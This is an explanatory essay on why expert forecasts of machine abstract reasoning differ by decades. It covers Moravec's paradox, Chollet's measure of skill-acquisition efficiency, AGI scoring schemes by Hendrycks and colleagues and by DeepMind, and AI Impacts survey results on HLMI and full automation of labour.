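# When machines will reason abstractly: why expert estimates differ by decades, and how the question compares with machine perception

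## What perception and abstract reasoning mean, and which was thought harder

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to build machines that can do what takes intelligence in people. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, one of the field's founding documents, aimed to make machines use language, "form abstractions and concepts" and improve themselves. Progress since then has been uneven, and people who describe it tend to divide the results into perception and abstract reasoning. Perception means turning raw input such as pixels or sound into labels, objects or measurements. Abstract reasoning means finding a rule or relation in a few cases and applying it to cases that look different.

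For most of the past decade, the usual view was that machines had nearly mastered narrow perception, such as recognising images, but were decades away from broad abstract reasoning. Thirty years earlier, leading researchers had ranked the difficulty of the two in almost the opposite order.

### One word, two tasks

Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates the difference between perception and abstract reasoning with two tasks. The first is to label a photograph of the Golden Gate "a bridge", and the second is to understand what someone means by bridging the gender gap.

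A program can label the photograph by matching patterns, without any information about what a bridge is for. In the deep-learning systems that came to dominate image recognition in the 2010s, a first layer of simple computing units picks out elementary patterns in the pixels, the next layer finds patterns among those patterns, and so on until the last layer produces a label. Engineers train the program by giving it many labelled photographs and adjusting it until its labels match the ones supplied.

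A program cannot recognize a bridge across the gender gap by matching pixels. A person who understands the phrase keeps a relation from ordinary bridges (two sides, a gap, and something that joins them) and ignores the steel, water and traffic. The same relation applies to a bridge loan, or to a leg stretched from a couch to a coffee table. Mitchell calls this step analogy, by which she means mapping the essence of one situation onto another. It lets people say what is on each side of a bridge across the gender gap, which a program trained only on labelled photographs cannot do.

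Perception and abstract reasoning are not fully separate in people. Mitchell argues that people also use analogy to recognise a ski race or a protest march, neither of which has a fixed look. Claims that machines had mastered perception were therefore most plausible for things like the Golden Gate, which looks similar from one photograph to the next.

She concluded in 2021 that no AI system at the time came anywhere close to humanlike abstraction. A present-day chatbot explains the gender-gap phrase correctly, but people still dispute whether it has applied a relation from one domain to another or has merely learned from many similar sentences.

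### Narrow systems, general systems and even odds

A narrow system is built or trained for a single task or a small family of tasks. The Obama White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (National Science and Technology Council, 2016) gives game playing, translation, self-driving vehicles and image recognition as examples. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on which people it must match and on how many tasks. The council's demanding version, which it calls General AI, requires behaviour at least as advanced as a person's across the full range of cognitive tasks.

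The distinction between narrow and general AI is separate from the one between perception and reasoning, because it concerns how much a system covers rather than what kind of work it does. A chess program reasons, in a sense, but it is very narrow. A machine might understand every use of the word "bridge" and still fall short of AGI because it could not find its way around a kitchen. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes researchers whom the White House consulted that year. One milestone they proposed on the way to General AI was a robot that cleans houses as well as a person does. A date for AGI is therefore a date for much more than abstract reasoning, though people often quote it as a date for abstract reasoning alone.

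Forecasters usually give such dates as 50% dates, meaning the year by which a forecaster, or a pooled group, gives an even chance that something will have happened. The White House report cites a survey of AI researchers in which half the respondents thought human-level General AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040, so the middle respondent's 50% date was about 2040. That respondent thought it about equally likely that such AI would not exist by then. A 50% date also doesn't show how sure a forecaster is. Two people may both give 2040, though one is confident that the event will happen between 2035 and 2045, and the other sees substantial chances both that it will happen next year and that it never will.

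### Vision as a summer's work

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recounts in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) that early AI researchers concentrated on chess and other reasoning tasks because they thought these were the hardest and most distinctively human. Seeing seemed more manageable, judging by what one leading laboratory planned to attempt in a few weeks.

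On 7 July 1966, Seymour Papert of the Artificial Intelligence Group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) circulated *The Summer Vision Project*, a memo proposing that the group's summer workers build "a significant part of a visual system" (Papert, 1966). Its list of duties names eleven people. The programs were to divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", describe the shape and surface of each region, and then name the objects by matching them against a vocabulary of known ones. The goal for July was to handle scenes of balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, against a plain background. The goals for August were patterned surfaces, such as a cigarette pack with writing on it, and then tools and cups.

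In its proposed method, the group treated vision as reasoning over a list of properties, which a few routines would first extract. It wanted rules that paired a pattern with an action, and it planned to recognise a cylinder from a written description in which one face was convex and smooth and another was bounded by four segments, two of them straight and parallel.

The memo is a single laboratory's work plan, and Papert does not claim in it that vision is easy. One reason he gave for choosing the task was that people could work on parts of it independently. Still, a group that expected its program to handle cups by the end of August had badly underestimated the difficulty. According to Ege Erdil's *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, programs could not outline each cat in a photograph as well as people do until the 2010s. Computers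 could multiply ten-digit numbers, which few people can do in their heads, in the 1950s.

### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. The principle that what people find hard is easy for machines, and vice versa, is called Moravec's paradox.

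Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has improved these abilities throughout. People therefore do both very well without noticing, and assume they are simple. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people do it badly and with effort, and they mistake their own lack of skill for difficulty in the task. An engineer starting from nothing should find abstract thought easier to copy than seeing or moving.

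Erdil accepts part of this and revises the rest. He argues that age alone cannot be what matters, because basic communication is an old skill and computers exchange information with each other far faster than people do. In his version, a skill must be old and have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction throughout that time. He also doubts that evolution could have stored knowledge directly in the brain. He estimates that the human genome holds about 400 megabytes and the brain's connections about 100 terabytes, so evolution can have shaped only the brain's layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts. He adds that the paradox surprises people because they judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers exceed the average, and nearly everyone is good at skills that have long been under selection. Erdil calls this account speculative.

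Narayanan rejects the paradox because nobody has tested it. A test would take a sample of all tasks and plot their difficulty for people against their difficulty for machines. Researchers have instead looked at the tasks that interest them, leaving out the many that are easy for both, such as measuring how bright an image is, and those that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts. Leaving out those two groups guarantees that the remaining tasks are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse, even if there is no such pattern across all tasks.

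The objection shows that the paradox is not a law, which undermines any forecast that relies on that law alone. It does not affect Moravec's observation that in 1988 programs played good checkers but were poor at vision.

Moravec's *The Universal Robot* (1991) rates computers as about level with people in "very narrow areas of rational thought", such as chess and theorem proving, and a million times less capable in perception. But it also lists common-sense knowledge and intuitive problem solving as weaknesses, alongside vision. Moravec's example is a medical program that may prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it has no model of people, diseases or bicycles. By that sorting, reasoning within a closed set of rules was easy, while labelling the Golden Gate Bridge and understanding the metaphor of a bridge across the gender gap were both hard.

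### After 2012

According to Narayanan, deep learning sharply improved object recognition around 2012 and 2013, and people stopped citing computer vision as proof of Moravec's paradox. He notes that the main ideas had been largely in place since the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out, but researchers had not yet used graphics processors to run them. Part of the apparent difficulty of vision was therefore a shortage of computing power. The White House report records that by 2015 the best program made fewer errors than people on one popular image-recognition test, by at least one measure. This success with images did not show whether common sense was also held back by a shortage of computing power.

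Once people no longer counted vision among the hard problems, open-ended reasoning remained. Two statements from the autumn of 2016 show how people then distinguished the two.

In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (2016), Andrew Ng, who led an AI team of some 1,200 people at the Chinese company Baidu, gave business executives a rule of thumb that AI can probably take over, now or soon, any mental task that takes an ordinary person less than a second of thought. His examples were spotting suspicious behaviour on security video, judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts. He based the rule on his observation that almost all recent progress came from software that takes an input A and quickly produces a simple response B, after training on many examples of both. A photo tagger, for instance, needs tens to hundreds of thousands of labelled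 pictures. He saw "no clear path yet" to higher levels of intelligence.

Ng called the rule "highly imperfect" in a talk quoted in *AI is the new electricity*. It sorts tasks by how long people think about them, but abstraction is often instant. In Mitchell's pair, labelling the photograph and understanding "bridging the gender gap" both take a fluent English speaker well under a second. The rule also doesn't cover slow tasks. Ten-digit multiplication takes a person minutes, yet machines could do it before they could label photographs. The rule was a sensible guide to which jobs supervised learning would reach in 2016, but it doesn't separate perception from reasoning.

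The second statement came from an October 2016 White House report, which described "a broad chasm" between narrow AI and General AI. It said that private-sector experts generally expected General AI not to arrive "for at least decades", and that the council agreed. The covering letter called it very unlikely within 20 years, that is, before 2036. As evidence, the report noted that decades of attempts to reach General AI by expanding narrow systems had made little progress, and that each application seemed to need its own methods. That argument is much weaker now that a single chatbot can translate, describe photographs and write software.

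Experts also agreed less than the sentence suggests. A footnote gives a range of expert estimates for AGI from 2030 to centuries away. The survey cited in the same report also fits poorly with the letter, because if half of the researchers surveyed gave at least even odds by 2040, few of them can have thought 2036 very unlikely. "At least decades" fairly summarized the cautious end of a wide range of views, but readers saw it presented as the view of the field.

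The Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman expressed a similar view in an interview with Creighton (2018), in *Machine Reasoning and the Rise of Artificial General Intelligences*. He expected that machines would still be very much lacking in understanding after ten years, but would have built up a young adult's knowledge after twenty or thirty. His example of the missing ability resembles Mitchell's. The systems of 2018 could recognise soccer players on a field, but would probably not infer that a person cycling down a city street in a soccer outfit was a soccer player.

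That agreement did not last, and forecasters now use the old paradox to support opposite predictions. Erdil concluded from it in 2024 that the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science would be automated relatively early, before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. Just over a year later, Narayanan argued that reasoning good enough to replace human experts in open-ended fields such as law or research was still very much unsolved, and that superhuman machine reasoning is a myth. More widely, informed people now date general reasoning in machines anywhere from the present to the second half of the century. Such a wide range needs explaining, because these people have watched the same systems and can read the same test results.

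## Theories that separate a trained skill from general reasoning

People read the same test results differently partly because a machine can earn a high score in more than one way. A student may pass a geometry exam by working out the problems, or by memorising an old paper that the teacher reuses. The teacher can find out which by setting new questions. It is harder to find questions that are new to a machine, which may have trained on more text, pictures or games than anyone could get through in a lifetime. There are several conflicting theories of what a general reasoner has that a well-trained specialist lacks.

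### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, recounts that in the 1970s many people thought chess required the whole range of rational thought. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world's best player, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but researchers found that the program and what they had learned by building it applied only to chess and similar board games. Playing chess well shows that a person has some general ability to learn, because nobody is born knowing the game, but it doesn't show this about a machine whose makers built in the skill.

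Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues that makers can raise a program's skill at a task either by writing in knowledge of the task, which he calls priors, or by adding training data. He gives the example of a program that stores situations in a table with the right response to each. When it meets a new situation, it finds the most similar one in the table and gives that response. With unlimited data, this program could master any video game, but it would be no better at handling unfamiliar situations than it was at the start.

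His real-life example is OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained on 45,000 years' worth of play at the video game Dota 2. It beat top players, but within days of its release to the public, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. It also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

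### From local to extreme generalisation

Generalisation means performing well on cases that differ from those met in training, and Chollet grades it by how different they are. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by checking every possible position doesn't generalise, because it has no unforeseen cases to handle. Local generalisation covers new examples of a familiar task, such as telling cats from dogs in new photographs after training on many labelled ones. Broad generalisation covers a whole field of activity, including situations the system's makers did not foresee. His examples are a car that drives itself anywhere and a robot that can walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and in 2019 the only examples he knew of were people and possibly some other animals.

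The task has to be new to the developers as well as to the machine. If an engineer studies a puzzle and writes a rule for it, the engineer has done the generalising. Chollet calls this stricter standard developer-aware generalisation.

On this scale, labelling a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge is local generalisation, and understanding "a bridge across the gender gap" comes much closer to extreme generalisation. Chollet put driving and making coffee in a strange kitchen a level above anything that machines could arguably do in 2019. Both tasks depend heavily on perception, so the scale doesn't run from perception at the bottom to reasoning at the top. In these terms, the dispute over today's chatbots is about whether they generalise broadly or only generalise locally from an enormous stock of examples.

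### The measure in symbols

Chollet treats a learning system as something that writes programs. During training, the system receives examples of a task, gets feedback and revises its program. The tester then freezes the program and scores it on new cases.

The measure compares the lengths of programs. Let S be the shortest program that reaches the pass mark in the test, and H(S) its length in bits. H(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when it can use X for free, so it is small if X already contains most of what S needs. Let T be the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples, and M the learning system before training. In simplified notation, Chollet's three quantities are:

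- Priors: P = [H(S) − H(S | M)] / H(S). This is the share of the passing program that the system already holds before training.
- Generalisation difficulty: G = H(S | T, M) / H(S). This is the share still missing for someone who has both the untrained system and the shortest program that fits the training examples. (Chollet's prose calls it the share that these "explain", but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained.)
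- Experience: E = the sum over all training steps of [H(S | Mₜ) − H(S | Mₜ, Dₜ)], divided by H(S). Mₜ is the system at step t and Dₜ is the data it receives then. Each step counts only for information that is relevant to the task and new to the system.

The simplest program that fits the training examples can fail the test. In Chollet's example, a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labelled false and 0.15 labelled true. The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on the test point, −0.1, whose correct label is true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

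For one task, the core of the measure is G / (P + E). Chollet multiplies this by the pass mark and by the value the tester places on reaching it. He then takes an expected value over the possible courses of training, so a learner that passes only some of the time gets less credit. Finally, he averages over all the tasks in question.

As an invented example, suppose the shortest program that passes the test is 1,000 bits long, and two systems, Quick and Slow, reach the same test score. Each starts with 100 of those bits, so P is 0.1. The untrained system and the simplest program that fits the training examples would together still leave 400 bits missing, so G is 0.4.

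Quick needs ten examples. Each contains 90 useful bits that are new to it, and it learns them all, so E is 10 × 90 / 1,000, or 0.9. Slow needs a hundred examples. It retains little from each one, so later examples still contain useful information that it failed to retain from earlier ones. The examples average 50 useful bits each, so its E is 100 × 50 / 1,000, or 5. The result is 0.4 / 1.0 = 0.40 for Quick and 0.4 / 5.1 = 0.08 for Slow, so Quick is about five times as intelligent on this task despite the equal test scores. Another 90 examples with nothing new in them would not have changed Quick's result.

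Suppose an engineer had written the whole passing program into a third system. Its P would be 1 and its G would be 0, because the system would have nothing left to work out. It would get the same test score as the others but have an intelligence of zero.

Nobody can apply the formula exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job. Chollet uses it to guide the design of tests. His benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), gives about three worked examples for each puzzle, keeps some puzzles secret from developers and lists the prior knowledge it requires.

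### A profile of abilities

Psychologists who measure intelligence give many people a range of tests and look at which scores rise and fall together. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one kind of test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single general factor, *g*, to explain this. The leading model today, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, puts *g* at the top, broad abilities below it and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. The broad abilities include visual processing and fluid reasoning, the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned routines.

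*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns this model into a test for machines. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The test covers ten equally weighted broad abilities and leaves out movement and touch. Each ability is divided into narrower ones with example tasks and, in many cases, pass marks on existing benchmarks. The paper applies the test to OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

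| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 did better at on-the-spot reasoning, which is close to fluid reasoning, than at visual processing. Much of the gap, which looks like a reversal of the old view that machines could see but not reason, comes from what each heading includes. GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction, for planning and for working out what other people know. Two other items test abstract reasoning by requiring the solver to find a rule, and GPT-5 earned two of their five points. One is induction, which Hendrycks and colleagues test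 with Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the solver finds the pattern in a set of figures and supplies the missing one. GPT-5 earned two points out of four on it. The other is adaptation, worth one point, which GPT-5 did not earn. It is tested by a card-sorting game whose unstated rule changes without warning.

Visual processing also includes producing images, solving spatial puzzles and scanning a complicated picture. GPT-5 earned two of the four points for perception alone, about the same proportion as for finding rules. The marking is also coarse. A system gets two perception points for proficiency at any one of five tasks, such as recognising objects, and the other two only for proficiency at all five, which include spotting physically impossible events in videos. GPT-5 scored zero for visual reasoning because it missed a standard requiring more than 80% on each of five benchmarks,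 one of them about reading clocks, so it may still have some ability to reason about pictures.

Chollet would object to much of this scheme. He wants tests of general intelligence to leave out abilities that people acquire through experience, such as reading and writing, because he sees no clear difference between these and skills. Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics supplied 29 of GPT-5's 57 points. Without those three categories, GPT-5 would score 28 out of 70, or 40%, and GPT-4 would score 13%. The progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is large with or without them.

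Hendrycks and colleagues defend equal weights as neutral. Fluid reasoning predicts people's scores on other tests, but they see no guarantee that it does so for machines. They also warn against relying on the total, since a system could score 90% and still be unable to remember anything from one day to the next. Researchers still use the scores, though they are out of date now that developers have released models stronger than GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), for instance, takes its figures for a frontier model from the 2025 table.

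### DeepMind's grid

In 2023 Google DeepMind proposed Levels of AGI, a scheme that places systems on a grid with two axes, performance and generality. As quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), performance is how a system compares with people on a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level. The generality axis has only two positions, narrow and general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) gives the scheme's definition of a general system as one that does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

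*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes the performance levels above "Emerging" as percentiles. A "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, counts as a Virtuoso system, but a narrow one. The general systems of about 2024 were only Emerging.

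DeepMind's scheme classifies systems by what they can do, regardless of the process they use, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains. Quick and Slow would therefore share a cell on the grid, although Chollet's measure puts them far apart. The scheme includes his central quantity, since it tests learning new skills, but only as one task among many. *Defining AI Agents* also reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to treating generality as all or nothing and propose five degrees of it. Degrees matter for systems such as a chatbot that writes well but can't read a clock, which neither "narrow" nor "general" describes well.

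DeepMind has since moved closer to the psychologists' view. Its *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) criticizes existing tests for missing parts of human cognition and lacking solid comparisons with people, and proposes a taxonomy of the abilities an AGI should match.

### Whether perception and abstraction come apart

Giving vision and reasoning separate rows in a profile makes sense only if they are different things to measure. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, argue that perception cannot be separated from the rest of cognition "even in principle". They define high-level perception as using concepts to make sense of a situation, from recognising an object to grasping an abstract relation. One of their examples is understanding the Iran-Contra affair, a political scandal of the 1980s, in terms of Watergate. This requires deciding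 which of the countless facts about each scandal matter, and the comparison influences that choice. Once someone has written down the few relevant facts in matching form, very little of the comparison is left to do.

They were criticising programs that received such descriptions ready-made, on the assumption that a separate module could one day supply them. Chollet's paper contains an example that supports their criticism, a 1960s program called ANALOGY that solved geometric puzzles from intelligence tests. In Chollet's view, its author had already solved the abstract form of the puzzles himself and written the solution into the program. Mitchell, who developed the analogy program Copycat with Hofstadter, agrees with the critics. In *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System* she defines analogy-making as perceiving different things as the same at some abstract level.

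In *Analogy Just Looks like High Level Perception*, Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) reply that researchers can usefully divide analogy into steps. A person retrieves a similar case from memory, lines up the two cases and carries inferences across, and then extracts what they share. They hold that lining up cases works the same way whatever the subject, so it makes sense to study it separately from how people build their descriptions of the cases. *Learning to See Analogies* (2020) recounts another complaint from critics of Hofstadter's programs, that the programs ran in toy worlds while rival models dealt with solar systems and the flow of water.

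Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different things. Forbus and colleagues are right that a researcher can test the lining-up on its own. But passing that test is only weak evidence that a machine could have found the relevant features itself. This problem affects Hendrycks and colleagues' induction test. Half of its points are for puzzles described in words, and whoever describes a puzzle has already decided which features to mention. The other half are for puzzles shown as pictures, where a wrong answer may come from misreading the picture.

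If Chalmers and colleagues are right, the claim that "perception is solved and reasoning is decades away" can only be true of perception in a narrow sense, such as labeling photographs. Machines would achieve perception in the full sense at the same time as abstraction.

### Which priors to grant

Chollet's measure is also hard to apply, because it requires deciding how much a system knew at the start. His formula lowers a system's score for all relevant prior knowledge, wherever it came from. He admits that nobody can fully quantify this knowledge in practice, so he recommends comparing only systems with similar priors and listing the priors that a test assumes. For ARC, he takes his list from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology that people are born with basic expectations about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and the geometry of space. He concedes that psychologists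 have not settled the exact list.

This choice greatly affects a chatbot's rating. A tester who treats general knowledge of language and the world as a fair starting point, since every adult has it, will find that the chatbot learns many new tasks from a handful of examples, but a tester who counts its training text as experience will find that it learns very slowly. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) accepts Chollet's general definition but notes that researchers can quantify its terms in different ways.

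A defender of the chatbot may add that evolution gave people a long training too. Chollet answers that evolution passes on very little information, and only about things that stay the same for a very long time, so people cannot be born with vast amounts of specialised knowledge. That fits Erdil's estimate of the genome's size. It is a good reason to think people learn efficiently, but it leaves open how much of an adult's schooling to count when an adult and a machine take the same test.

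The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. Chollet presents his definition as a useful goal for researchers, not as the only true one.

### What each theory gives a forecaster to date

A forecaster who takes DeepMind's Competent level as AGI is predicting when a system will do as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) says that this level comes closest to what most people mean by AGI. Developers could reach it by training on one kind of task after another, however inefficiently. Hendrycks and colleagues require full marks on all ten abilities, which in October 2025 they thought unlikely within a year. Chollet regards intelligence as a matter of degree, so his theory has no natural endpoint. A forecaster who follows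 him has to pick a range of tasks and estimate when machines will learn them from as little practice as people need. Developers can't bring that date forward just by adding training data.

Forecasting questions add their own conditions. *How Far Are We From AGI* describes one on the forecasting site Metaculus that also requires the system to assemble a model car. A delay in robotics would push back the forecast date for that question even if progress in abstract reasoning had not slowed.

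Even a single theory can yield very different dates. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, the total score rose by 30 points between the 2023 model and the 2025 model. At that rate, it would reach 100 in about 2028. The score for long-term memory storage was zero in both years, so extending that trend gives no date.

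## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasters

Most of the dates people quote for human-level AI come from surveys. The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. In the latest round, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but their answers to a very similar question about occupations put the 50% date at 2098.

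### Four rounds of one survey

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first round, which went to 1,634 authors from two machine-learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds. In 2023 the researchers added three conferences and a journal, and paid each respondent $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes.

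AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth round in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. It announced the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. A Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives more of the figures. The organisers sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, of which they analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake.

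Each round covers two events. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) exists when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, respondents are asked to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

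| Answers from | Responses (rate) | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 (10%) | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The change of sample does not explain this shift. Grace and colleagues found that 2023 respondents who had published at the two original conferences had an HLMI date within a few months of everyone else's.

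The pooled forecast put high-level machine intelligence 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in December 2024. The latest answers are nearly two years old and predate GPT-5.

### Perception and reasoning in the task forecasts

AI Impacts also asks about individual tasks, which bear more directly on the difference between perception and abstract reasoning than HLMI does. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year if it chose to. In 2023 each respondent judged four of the 39 tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates.

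Two of the tasks mostly involve perception. One is to transcribe speech in varied accents and a noisy room as well as a typical person. The other is to recognise a new object, such as a platypus, in ordinary photographs after seeing one labelled picture of it. The reasoning tasks include matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, and devising and proving theorems that a top mathematics journal would publish, routinely and without help. The 2023 round added solving a famous open problem. Each date below is the year by which the forecast gives a 50% chance that machines will be able to do the task. The two latest dates for 2023 come from VentureBeat, which reported them as 22 and 27 years from the survey.

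| Task | 2016 round | 2023 round |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe speech | about 2024 | by 2033 |
| Recognise an object seen once | about 2025 | by 2033 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | about 2050 | by 2033 |
| Produce publishable theorems | about 2059 | about 2045 |
| Solve a long-unsolved problem | not asked | about 2050 |

The 2016 column reflects the view that perception was nearly solved and reasoning was decades away. Researchers then expected machines to succeed at the contest, the easier of the two mathematical tasks, about 25 years after the perception tasks. By 2023 they expected success at the contest within ten years, and the earlier estimate of 2050 has since proved far too late. The estimate for publishable theorems also moved earlier, but only to about 2045, and researchers expected machines to solve a long-unsolved problem in about 2050.

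In 2023, only six of the 39 tasks had a 50% date more than ten years away. One was installing the wiring in a new house. The other five were research or close to it: replicating a machine-learning paper, running a new study and writing it up, producing theorems, solving an open problem, and working out the equations that govern a virtual world by experimenting inside it.

Mathematical research is a demanding example of abstract reasoning, though, because it also takes years of accumulated knowledge and a sense of which theorems are worth proving. Three other tasks fit the definition better, since they mainly require finding a rule from little evidence: the virtual-world task, playing an unfamiliar computer game as well as a human novice after less than ten minutes, and translating a newly discovered language with the help of one bilingual document. In 2023 the pooled forecast put the game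 and the translation within ten years, and the virtual-world task was the earliest of the six tasks expected to take longer. So the researchers expected professional-level mathematics, but not all abstract reasoning, to take until the middle of the century.

The task forecasts also make the 13-year shift in the HLMI date harder to interpret. Across the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, the 50% date moved earlier by only one year on average, and for 11 tasks it moved later. Grace and colleagues compared the two rounds among respondents who had been free to name a year. The date for speech transcription moved nearly three years earlier, the date for publishable theorems did not change, and the date for the virtual-world task moved three and a half years later, a shift that just missed statistical significance. None of the 32 dates moved as far as the HLMI date. If researchers had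 revised the HLMI date because machines had proved better than expected at particular kinds of reasoning, the dates for those tasks should have moved too.

One possible explanation is that respondents came to expect AI to speed up its own development. In the same comparison, the predicted date for automating the job of AI researcher came nearly 22 years closer. But the survey had no question about why people had changed their minds, and most of the 2023 respondents had not taken part in 2022.

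### The 56-year gap between tasks and occupations

In all four rounds, respondents placed full automation of labor (FAOL) more than 50 years later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). This is puzzling, because machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too.

The answers about single occupations look just as odd. In 2023 the pooled 50% dates for automating surgeons and AI researchers were both later than the date for HLMI, even though HLMI covers every task, including those in surgery and AI research. AI research also came later than HLMI in 2016. Respondents put its automation 80 to 124 years away, depending on where they had studied, while the pooled date for HLMI was 45 years away. Individual respondents may not have contradicted themselves, because AI Impacts gives the HLMI and FAOL questions to different people.

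Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they point out two differences in the questionnaire. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science will continue without major disruption. The FAOL question, unlike the HLMI question, follows a series of questions about particular jobs. Respondents first estimate when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. Just before the FAOL question, they name an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last to be automated and estimate when that will happen.

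When respondents in 2023 named jobs likely to be among the last automated, the most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91 mentions), the sciences (77) and health care (56). A computer scientist who thinks of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as one very capable machine, and of full automation of labor (FAOL) as a list of jobs ending in "mathematician", could give quite different dates for them.

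AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) prints the two questions in full, and they are so alike that people discussing the results easily confuse the terms. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the gap to wording, but it describes HLMI as AI that can carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That definition comes from an earlier survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and is much easier to meet, because a machine could match an average worker in most professions and still be worse than people at thousands of tasks. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 50% chance of meeting the easier standard by around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. When AI Impacts asked researchers about its stricter definition a few years later, the 50% date was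 2061.

The share of human work that a definition covers can matter just as much within one survey. *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2020) asked people at AI conferences in 2018 when machines would be able to do different shares of the tasks people are paid to do. The 50% date was 25 years away for 90 percent of tasks and 50 years away for 99 percent. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler, Anderljung and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in late 2019 about machines that could do all or almost all the tasks people can. Their 50% date was 2060, almost the same as in the AI Impacts rounds before and after.

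### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to one of two forms of each timing question. Half give the number of years until HLMI has a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing, and the other half give the probability that it will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. A person with settled beliefs would answer both forms consistently. For example, someone who thinks HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 20 years should answer 20 years in the first form and 50 percent in the second.

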